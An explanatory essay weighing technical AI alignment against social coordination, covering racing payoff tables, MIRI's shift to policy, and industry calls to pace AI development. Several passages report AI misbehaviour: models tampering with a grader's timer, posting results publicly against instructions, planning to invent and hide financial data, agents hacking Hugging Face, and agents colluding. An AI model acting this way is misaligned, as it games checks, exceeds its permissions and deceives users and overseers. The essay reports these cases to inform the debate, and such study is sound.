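# Technical alignment or social coordination: which should come first, and where strategy ends and technical research begins

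## The two problems and what it means to put one first

Technical alignment and social coordination are two problems in reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technical alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their developers or users intend. Social coordination is the problem of getting companies, states and publics to act together on AI when each gains by acting alone. Money and skilled researchers are scarce, and people who take the risks seriously disagree about which problem should come first.

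*Position*, a paper on the meanings of "AI alignment" (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), traces the worry about machines escaping human control back at least to Alan Turing in 1951. The best-known version of this worry is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses both how to control a system far more capable than people and what happens when rival projects race to build one. A research field grew up around these questions, and the phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016. In 2016, Bostrom also published a mathematical model, with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, of developers who skimp on safety to finish first.

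In 2026 the question of which problem to put first became pressing for the AI companies themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe how, that September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival American firms soon backed the idea. In an open letter, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

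AI governance means the norms, laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. AI strategy is research into which goals and actions would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, though many people use the term loosely for anything other than technical research. A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to developing more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. For example, an open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, while a statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

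### The technical alignment problem

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small, clear failure of alignment. It was published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. In one task, METR asked a model to speed up a kernel, a small program for heavy calculation, and an automatic grader scored the result. METR found that in 6 of 24 runs the model cheated by overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's answer.

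METR rejects the explanation that the models misunderstood the request, because they could tell that users would not want such behaviour and disavowed cheating when asked. The problem is defined by what a system *tries* to do because a model can understand a request and still do something else. A model that attempts the task honestly and writes a slow kernel lacks skill, and more training on kernels may fix that. More skill would not obviously stop a model from tampering with the timer, and might make it better at tampering.

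Developers still meet such failures in newer systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long-running tasks that took unwanted actions the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, then restored it in limited form after adding new tests and monitoring. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses one case in which the model was told to post its results only to an internal channel but got around its restrictions and posted them publicly. The public project it was working on did ask for results in that form, so the model followed one instruction and broke another. Nobody came to harm, but people in the field worry about the same kind of failure in a system with far more power and far less supervision.

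Jha and colleagues separate three uses of the word "alignment". An aligned system can mean one that carries out its tasks reliably, one that does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, or one that does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. Work that serves one of these aims can hurt another. Making a model invent fewer false statements improves its reliability, but a researcher who fears a takeover may object that it also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. The technical alignment problem is defined here by what developers and users intend, so a takeover against their wishes would be the worst failure, while harm that the developer knowingly accepts falls outside the problem.

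### The social coordination problem

Even if researchers find alignment methods that work, developers still have to use them, and doing so takes time and money that a rival can spend on moving faster. The size of this "efficiency gap" between safe and unsafe systems is disputed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* how the pressure spreads. When one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. They call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

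A table with two developers, A and B, makes the logic exact. The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) and represent how good each outcome is for each developer, though only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

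If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. Both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Goodwill and better information do not solve the two developers' problem, because A gains by racing even if B promises to hold back and A fully believes the promise. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make holding back the better choice in both columns. But somebody has to detect racing and impose the penalty, and two rival companies or states may have nobody above them who can. Restraint in this sense need not end competition. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree on a minimum safety standard and still compete over everything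 else. They suggest that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

How well the table fits real AI development is disputed, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves do not treat it as final. They start with the pro-racing view that a mutual race is worth 2 to each side, and lower that figure to 1 to reflect the risks of haste. Then they lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring the lasting dominance that racers hope for. Racing then no longer beats restraint against a rival who holds back, so mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning neither side gains by leaving it. This stability is fragile because racing is still never worse than restraint, and is better if the rival races.

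*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers a wider range of cases. In its model, two states choose between a pause and a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends mostly on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning. If they fear it little, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one form of this case. If they fear it enough, both pause. Between these extremes, under some conditions the leader pauses and the laggard races, and under others each state would pause if it could be sure the other would too. If the 4 in the table is changed to a 2, it shows this last case, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Trust and verification may be enough here, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs a change in the payoffs.

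Low risk can remove the dilemma. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both play safe, so without any risk of disaster at the end, both do better by racing. Mutual safety yields a higher total only once the accumulated risk passes about 13 percent, while the unsafe choice stays tempting in every round.

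The choice is more complicated than this because real firms watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that continually choose how fast to advance capabilities while safety research advances at a steady rate. When capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, either racing or pacing (roughly, letting capabilities grow no faster than safety) can be stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model care only about profit, which gives some reason to think that restraint does not require altruism. Restraint still depends on the shared danger being large enough and, in practice, on the firms recognising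 it.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment, which helps to show where technical work stops being sufficient. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other people. It has *social alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The technical alignment problem is close to the problem of achieving direct alignment.

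Direct alignment requires the operator to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn it into the right actions, and it can fail at any of these steps. Social alignment can fail even when all three go well. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment, even though the software and its effects can be identical in both cases.

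The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Mark has a reason to fix a system that frustrates his own aims, but unless he is a perfect altruist, he may have no reason to fix one that harms strangers. Korinek and Balwit therefore turn to governance: informal norms, bans and minimum standards, taxes and subsidies, and in some cases rules that apply directly to the AI system as well as to its operator. Governance also has to settle what society wants. People disagree, and no voting method turns every set of individual preferences into one consistent ranking, so they ask only that AI systems respect the choices people generally agree on.

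Social alignment describes how an AI system relates to the people it affects, while social coordination is something that companies and states do. The connection between them is clearest at the global level. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should not cause human extinction, according to Korinek and Balwit, but most laws stop at national borders and countries compete with one another, so there are few ways to hold every developer to that goal.

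### Three meanings of "priority"

To say that one problem has priority over the other can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often slide between them.

Putting one problem first can be a claim about *necessity*, meaning which problem people must solve if the outcome is to be good. Korinek and Balwit argue that both are necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe, and technical alignment by itself removes only one of them, takeover by a misaligned system. The other four are misuse by whoever controls an aligned system, preventive war between states, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI under competitive pressure, though they grant that aligned systems might help with these. Coordination alone is enough only for people who would accept never building a safe system, because an agreement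 to stop does not provide a way to build one.

Putting one problem first can also be a claim about timing, meaning which has to be solved first. Even a problem that must be solved may be able to wait. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that safety research depends on the ability to hold back, because if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before the next ones replace them. People who favour speed reply that alignment researchers need more capable systems to study, so a slowdown would delay alignment research too.

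Finally, it can be a claim about the *margin*, where the next researcher or dollar does the most good. This depends on how many people already work on each problem, whether anyone knows how to make progress, and who is asking. The next dollar may do less good on the larger problem if that problem is already crowded or nobody has a promising idea. Korinek and Balwit can therefore consistently say that both kinds of alignment are needed and call the creation of governance institutions one of the most urgent challenges of our time.

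One person can give three different answers. Imagine a machine-learning researcher who thinks a good outcome needs both aligned systems and an agreement among those who build them. On necessity, her answer is "both". On timing, she says coordination, because she expects alignment to take fifteen years and dangerous systems to arrive in five. On the margin, she says technical alignment, because she believes governments will act only after a public accident, whatever one more campaigner does, while a research group she knows is stuck because it lacks someone with her training. If she then learned that a promising treaty effort was short of technical advisers, she might decide to work on coordination instead, without changing any of her other views.

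## The case for putting technical alignment first

People who would put technical alignment first usually make three claims. The first is that a good outcome needs a technical solution, because developers who do not know how to build a safe system will eventually build an unsafe one, and an agreement between them would only delay this. The second is that strong global coordination is unlikely. The third is that technical knowledge is useful whether or not governments cooperate.

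The case needs all three claims, because even if a problem must be solved, the next researcher may do more good working on a different one. The claims about coordination and about the reach of technical knowledge give her a reason to think she will do more good on the technical side.

### Why developers would need a solution, and might not get an agreement

The payoff table for developers A and B helps explain why a technical solution might be necessary. A gets 4 for racing alone because it ends up with a powerful system that it controls. If nobody knows how to build a system that does what its developer wants, A cannot get that payoff, and it hardly matters who finishes first. An agreement between A and B then only postpones the disaster until the agreement lapses or somebody breaks it. The delay is still worth having, since people live through the extra years and can use them for research,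 but on this view only the research can end the danger. However, two developers who both believed they could not control the result would have little reason to race. The race continues partly because each thinks it will solve the problem in time, or that a rival's system would be worse than its own.

Sceptics doubt that countries would coordinate on a pause, because a country that refuses to join, or joins and carries on in secret, stands to gain both economically and militarily. Every state that could build advanced AI would have to take part, and their governments would have to accept that alignment is as hard as the pessimists think. Sceptics add that states have rarely given up a powerful and profitable technology. The ban on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a partial counterexample. Many industries relied on CFCs and had to replace them with costlier substitutes, but CFCs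 gave no country a military advantage.

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, which suggests that rivals can agree at least in principle. But according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development, and President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence. Public support commits a company to little, and a slowdown without Meta, Nvidia or the US government would be hard to sustain.

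Coordination also comes in degrees, so someone can doubt that a binding global agreement will ever happen and still support smaller steps. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* calls a voluntary, temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea" but says it would do little by itself to improve the odds of survival.

Technical knowledge has an advantage over a treaty, which works only while its parties keep to it. A good training method stays usable after a change of government, can spread from one company to another, and could be used by a single leading company or an international project. It could also make regulation easier. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that if developers can align a model to any target, governments can regulate models with loosely worded requirements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means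 AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work.) But if the method makes a system much slower or less capable, developers have an incentive not to use it, and the coordination problem returns.

### A dispute from 2018

In comments from 2018, two people argued about which problem should come first. Christiano (2017) had offered about $120,000 for independent alignment research, normally at $10,000 a month for up to a year, in *Funding for alignment research*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in March 2018. One reader commented that solving alignment could wait because governments and other institutions should be better prepared first, and worried that safety research also advances AI capabilities.

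David Krueger, an AI researcher who posted as "capybaralet", thought people worried too much about this side effect, since far more researchers were already working on capabilities. But he agreed that improving institutions seemed more important at the time than technical work. A defender of technical work replied that anyone equally able to do either should generally choose it. Krueger asked for arguments, and the best he could think of was that making a big impact on institutions might be harder. Still, he thought strong global coordination was "necessary and sufficient", while technical safety was plausibly neither.

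The defender disagreed on both counts. They argued that things could go well without strong coordination before AGI, and that coordination would not be enough without an alignment solution, because a world that never builds AGI was an unrealistic goal. They added that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would consider never building AGI an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose so much of its potential.

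Krueger explained that he had called coordination necessary because a technical solution might not be enough. Today's institutions were not designed for superintelligent actors, he argued, and people might not develop new ones in time. He had called it sufficient because a world that could agree never to build AGI would have that as a backup plan while researchers worked until they were satisfied that AGI was safe, if it could be made safe at all. He admitted that such an agreement was unlikely.

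The defender thought this fell short of what "necessary and sufficient" usually means, and quoted MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said, "Nobody knows how to make the nice AI." Yudkowsky argued that good intentions do not help a developer who lacks this knowledge, and that an arms race between unsafe systems is not worth discussing. The quotation apparently comes from MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast conversation. MIRI later changed course and put coordination first.

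The defender concluded that a technical solution is clearly necessary, while strong coordination is helpful but not necessary. A leading company might build a sufficiently aligned AGI and use it to save the world, and the defender did not find this especially implausible compared with other paths to a good outcome. The defender thought a permanent world government without AGI, established by leaders like Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, was much less likely. The defender granted that progress on either problem makes the other easier, but expected a 5 percent cut in existential risk to be much harder to achieve through coordination work than through technical work. A final reply questioned whether developers would share designs for safe AI, and whether there would be a clear signal that someone had found one.

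### Testing "necessary" and "sufficient"

Something is necessary for a good outcome if no good outcome can happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees one. The table sets out the four possible combinations and where the two sides disagree.

| | Strong global coordination | No strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical solution** | Good on both views | Defender: can go well. Krueger: unclear, because institutions may not cope |
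| **No technical solution** | Krueger: safe while nobody builds AGI. Defender: unrealistic, and perhaps a catastrophe in itself | Bad on both views |

Coordination is strictly necessary only if both outcomes in the right-hand column are bad, but Krueger's argument shows at most that a technical solution may need help from institutions. Good national laws might provide enough of that help without a global agreement.

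A technical solution is strictly necessary only if both outcomes in the bottom row are bad. The defender does not show this either, because a world that never builds AGI also never suffers a catastrophe caused by AGI. That world may be unrealistic, but a low probability would not make it a bad outcome. Whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on what people want, and a permanent ban would be enough only for people who can do without the benefits of advanced AI.

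There is no strong case that either technical alignment or social coordination is enough by itself. An agreement never to build AGI would prevent the disaster almost by definition, but only for as long as it held. A technical solution does not guarantee a good outcome, because developers may decline to use it and an operator may use an aligned system to seize power. Even in the scenario favoured by defenders of putting alignment first, the leading company needs enough of a lead to be careful, and must then stop less careful rivals from building unsafe systems. The company's power replaces coordination, so the outcome depends on what the company wants.

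In his collected comments on the Alignment Forum, Krueger has since argued that alignment would not solve gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence to AI. He imagines an aligned system telling its operator that it can build a successor, but that the successor has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An operator afraid of losing to a rival might accept the offer.

Both sides mostly make claims about likelihood, and some made-up numbers show how much depends on the two disputed cases, where we get either a technical solution or strong coordination but not both. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a technical solution and, independently, a 5 percent chance of strong coordination, and that the outcome is certain to be good with both and bad with neither. Someone who leans toward putting technical alignment first might say that a technical solution alone gives a 70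 percent chance of a good outcome, and coordination alone gives 10 percent. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of a technical solution then raises the chance of a good outcome by about 7 points, while adding ten points to the chance of coordination raises it by less than 2.

If the 70 and the 10 are swapped, the gains become about 1 point for technical work and nearly 8 for coordination. Strong coordination is equally unlikely in both versions, so pessimism about it is not enough to decide which should come first. Evidence that ten points of coordination take far more effort to gain than ten points of technical progress would help the defender, who believed something like this but offered no figures for it.

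### Would a pause stall alignment research?

In 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most capable models, some critics of a pause argued that it would harm alignment research even if governments agreed to it. They reasoned that people rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers need to observe how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would limit this work to existing models.

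The critics compare a pause to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. The critics think this work did very little to help align powerful AI. Later methods, such as training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, made the models both more useful and better behaved. The critics conclude that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, and that it may be impossible to stop one while the other flourishes.

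Critics of a pause also worry about how it would end. A pause might stop the training of new models while chips keep improving. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it would be 16 times greater after ten years. Developers could then make a sudden leap when the pause ends, leaving researchers little time to notice and correct failures. If only some countries pause, the work may move to places with looser rules. If every country pauses, the critics fear that a body strong enough to enforce the ban could become a permanent tyranny. They prefer gradual progress, in which each system is only modestly more capable than the last and researchers can use the older ones to help align it.

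Some failures seem to appear only in more capable models. Researchers with only weaker models might have missed the failures that OpenAI found in its long-running model of July 2026.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is less convincing. Researchers then had no capable models, whereas a pause now would leave them with models far stronger than GPT-4 and more time to study them. There was a small test of this in August 2026, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and evaluations. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, while much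 other work stayed paused. So pausing frontier training need not stop alignment research. But this pause was short, and researchers might learn much less from the same models in the tenth year of a pause than in the first month.

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and training adjusts those numbers to improve a score. The critics also argued that this process would almost certainly weaken a network's secret plan to kill people, because the plan does nothing to improve the score. But hiding a mistake can improve the score if the grader does not notice it.

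Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. All six cases came from training or evaluation, and OpenAI warned that they do not indicate how common such behaviour is. Still, they show that concealment can persist through at least part of training, which makes it harder to trust that gradual progress will correct every failure in time.

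*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* replies to opponents of a pause by asking them to consider realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only if it significantly restrains AI development. Someone who rejects restraint even then is in effect saying that "our plan is to die". The essay argues especially for "building the brakes", or creating the option to slow down in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. A critic who opposes a pause today could accept this, because preparing a brake does not take capable models away from researchers.

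The reply is strongest for an ideal form of restraint, but the critics mainly worry about the kind that real governments would adopt. Their points about chips and non-participating countries are good reasons to reject a badly designed pause, but they don't show that alignment research would benefit from having no way to stop.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Shah and colleagues' April 2025 paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. It concentrates on misuse, in which a user sets out to cause harm, and misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge the model's work. In case the training has failed, they then monitor the model and restrict its access as they would with an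 untrusted insider.

The paper leaves out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues say these risks often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. This is a reason for a developer to work on the technical problem, but it may not apply to a government or a campaigner. Shah and colleagues also call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want common standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

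DeepMind's technical plan does not assume that anyone will slow down. DeepMind thinks powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and then speed up its own development, so it favours safety methods that developers can apply at short notice and expects AI to take on more of the safety work. The plan does not rely on any limit to how much progress happens in a given year, but it does rely on capabilities growing without large jumps as computing power and research effort gradually increase. This lets DeepMind test its methods as it goes. If rivals do not adopt similar methods, though, the world would still face their unsafe systems, however well DeepMind followed its plan.

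OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further in making the pace of development depend on technical evidence. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term aim, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

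The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records that an AI agent cannot alter. They would also contain models in secure environments and monitor them live, with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them all and still release or use a model carelessly.

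A company can adopt these measures without anyone else's agreement, but they take time. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow its releases, citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI had held back.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. He asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promises that OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. National rules could stop an American rival from gaining an advantage by skimping on safety, but a developer abroad could still do so.

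## The case for putting coordination first

People put coordination first for two reasons. Some expect dangerous AI systems to arrive before anyone knows how to align them, and want governments to delay those systems. Others think aligned systems could still do great harm, by interacting badly or serving the wrong people, so the world would need strong institutions even if researchers solved the technical problem. These reasons can support different policies. People who only want a delay could support lifting a ban once alignment methods work, while those who doubt that alignment is enough expect restraint to still be necessary then.

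### The argument from time

The argument from time compares how long people will take to build a system too powerful to control with how long they will take to learn to align one. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away (MIRI 2024). Suppose they are right and alignment needs another 30 years of research at the current pace (an invented number). Doubling the pace would produce a solution in year 15, six years too late. Delaying AGI by 21 years would leave enough time at the current pace, as would a six-year delay if the pace doubled.

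If alignment needs only ten more years, a slightly larger research effort would solve it without a treaty. The case for coordination first is therefore only as strong as the belief that alignment is a long way off, and nobody has a good way to estimate how far off it is.

MIRI came to that belief slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main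 effort.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced the change of course in January 2024. He wrote that MIRI had until recently put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international halt, whose difficulties were obvious. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, which left less time for research. The public also listened more than MIRI had expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt was TIME magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

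MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Failing that, it wanted governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. This comparison can be correct even if an international agreement has only a small chance.

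MIRI holds that alignment is infeasible in the time available, which leaves open that it is feasible in principle. Soares has said that he does not find the problem extraordinarily hard technically, and compares it to mastering any other scientific field. He is pessimistic because it seems to him that nobody is working on the hardest parts, and he does not expect most people to see that they need to until it is too late.

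Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, wrote in a footnote to the announcement that MIRI's advantage lay in research. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards, and she expected that over the next one to three years, persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than regulation. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

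MIRI has since stated its position more strongly. At the end of 2024, it called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier research. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for the claim in its title. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) makes the slightly more cautious claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

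MIRI also worked out what governments would have to agree to. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk from August 2025, proposed an international body to monitor AI development, a ban on large-scale training, and restrictions on research. Three months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out an example of such an agreement, which would stop dangerous advances in capabilities but let people keep using current, safe AI. MIRI still employs technical researchers, but many of them now work on questions that a treaty raises. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports six new papers from its governance team in June 2026.

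### What the AI companies' staff and Amodei ask for

Some people at the companies MIRI wants to stop now also make the argument from time. In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

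The signatories think AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

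The signatories do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the statement as a request to prepare for coordination later, and would himself go somewhat further. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. Shortly before, US officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Washington could therefore already hold back individual American models, but not Chinese ones, which is presumably why the signatories want the effort to be international.

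In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei goes further and calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei had explained some of his reasons in June, when he wrote that the risks of AI had become undeniable in the preceding months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious risks to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might follow soon.

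MIRI, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei all think developers need more time than competition allows, but they disagree about how much. MIRI would prohibit superintelligence until the field's understanding has changed drastically. Amodei would let capabilities keep growing at a rate that safety research and institutions can match. Someone could sign *Pacing the Frontier* without wanting development to slow this year. The signatures show that many people inside the companies share MIRI's worry about timing, but not that they support its ban. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among America's AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no single company can risk starting it.

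### Aligned systems in groups

An AI system that faithfully serves its operator will also act on the operator's incentives, even harmful ones. In the payoff table for developers A and B, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If each had a perfectly aligned AI adviser that served only its operator's payoff, both advisers would recommend racing. Both developers would then get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced, even though both advisers were working as intended.

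Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a more general version of this point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). He argues that alignment does not "compose". Even if every system in a group is aligned, the group may not be, and an aligned group may still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions and incentives change. Developers would have to establish alignment again at each level. Großmann also denies that alignment is solvable, but his argument about sufficiency does not depend on that claim.

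He cites four experiments from 2026:

- De Marzo and colleagues studied how opinions spread among AI agents. They counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that pressure to conform can push a whole population to the opposite position.
- Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives its Claude models. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on the ethical principles.
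- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and a private channel. Without any instruction to collude, some agents used the channel to pursue conflicting goals, and the group's performance fell. Agents who discussed colluding did not always go through with it.
- Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted. The models and prompts stayed the same, but the group's decisions changed substantially.

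Großmann points out that these studies use different notions of alignment, and that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned initially. Shen and colleagues' results are the most relevant because they compare individuals with groups on the same ethical standard. The other studies support his claim less strongly, since an agent that changes its opinion under social pressure has not obviously become misaligned, and a decision that depends on who speaks first may be arbitrary without being harmful.

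METR's investigation of a real incident suggests that being in a group can weaken an AI agent's restraint. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on, noting "task impossible, peers doing it". METR classed the incident as misalignment, so it is not an example of aligned systems failing together.

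Harm can also arise when every agent sticks to its task. Großmann gives the example of software that tells police where to patrol. When more officers patrol a district, they record more crime there, and the software learns from these records and sends still more officers. In another of his examples, a small hacking group encounters a target built on unfamiliar software. An AI system explains how the software is built, interprets some logs and adapts some code. It may properly do any of these things for anyone, but they enable the group to carry out an attack it would otherwise have abandoned.

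Many researchers would object that alignment is supposed to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI. Großmann replies that nobody can tell in advance which effects will become catastrophic, because small changes in a complex society can spread and reinforce each other. That uncertainty is a good reason to watch and prepare for such effects, but it does not show that they are likely to cause a catastrophe. A researcher who fears a takeover by a misaligned system could accept everything Großmann says about groups and still put alignment first.

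### Safety as a task without an end

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe comes from the combined effects of many systems and people, and if whoever controls the AI is reliably benevolent and responsible. He thinks both conditions are highly uncertain. If powerful AI spreads as earlier technologies did, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

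Casper compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have practically solved what he calls the nuclear alignment problem, since reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. Nuclear war is still a danger because of human institutions. He concludes that AI safety will be an unending struggle without a decisive moment, and that the field should focus on building government capacity, making developers more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

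People can worry about institutions instead of exploding reactors because engineers did the technical work. If that work is still unfinished for advanced AI, the comparison is little help in deciding where effort should go now. Casper, however, thinks alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already, and that a catastrophe would probably start with somebody who ignored the best practices of the time.

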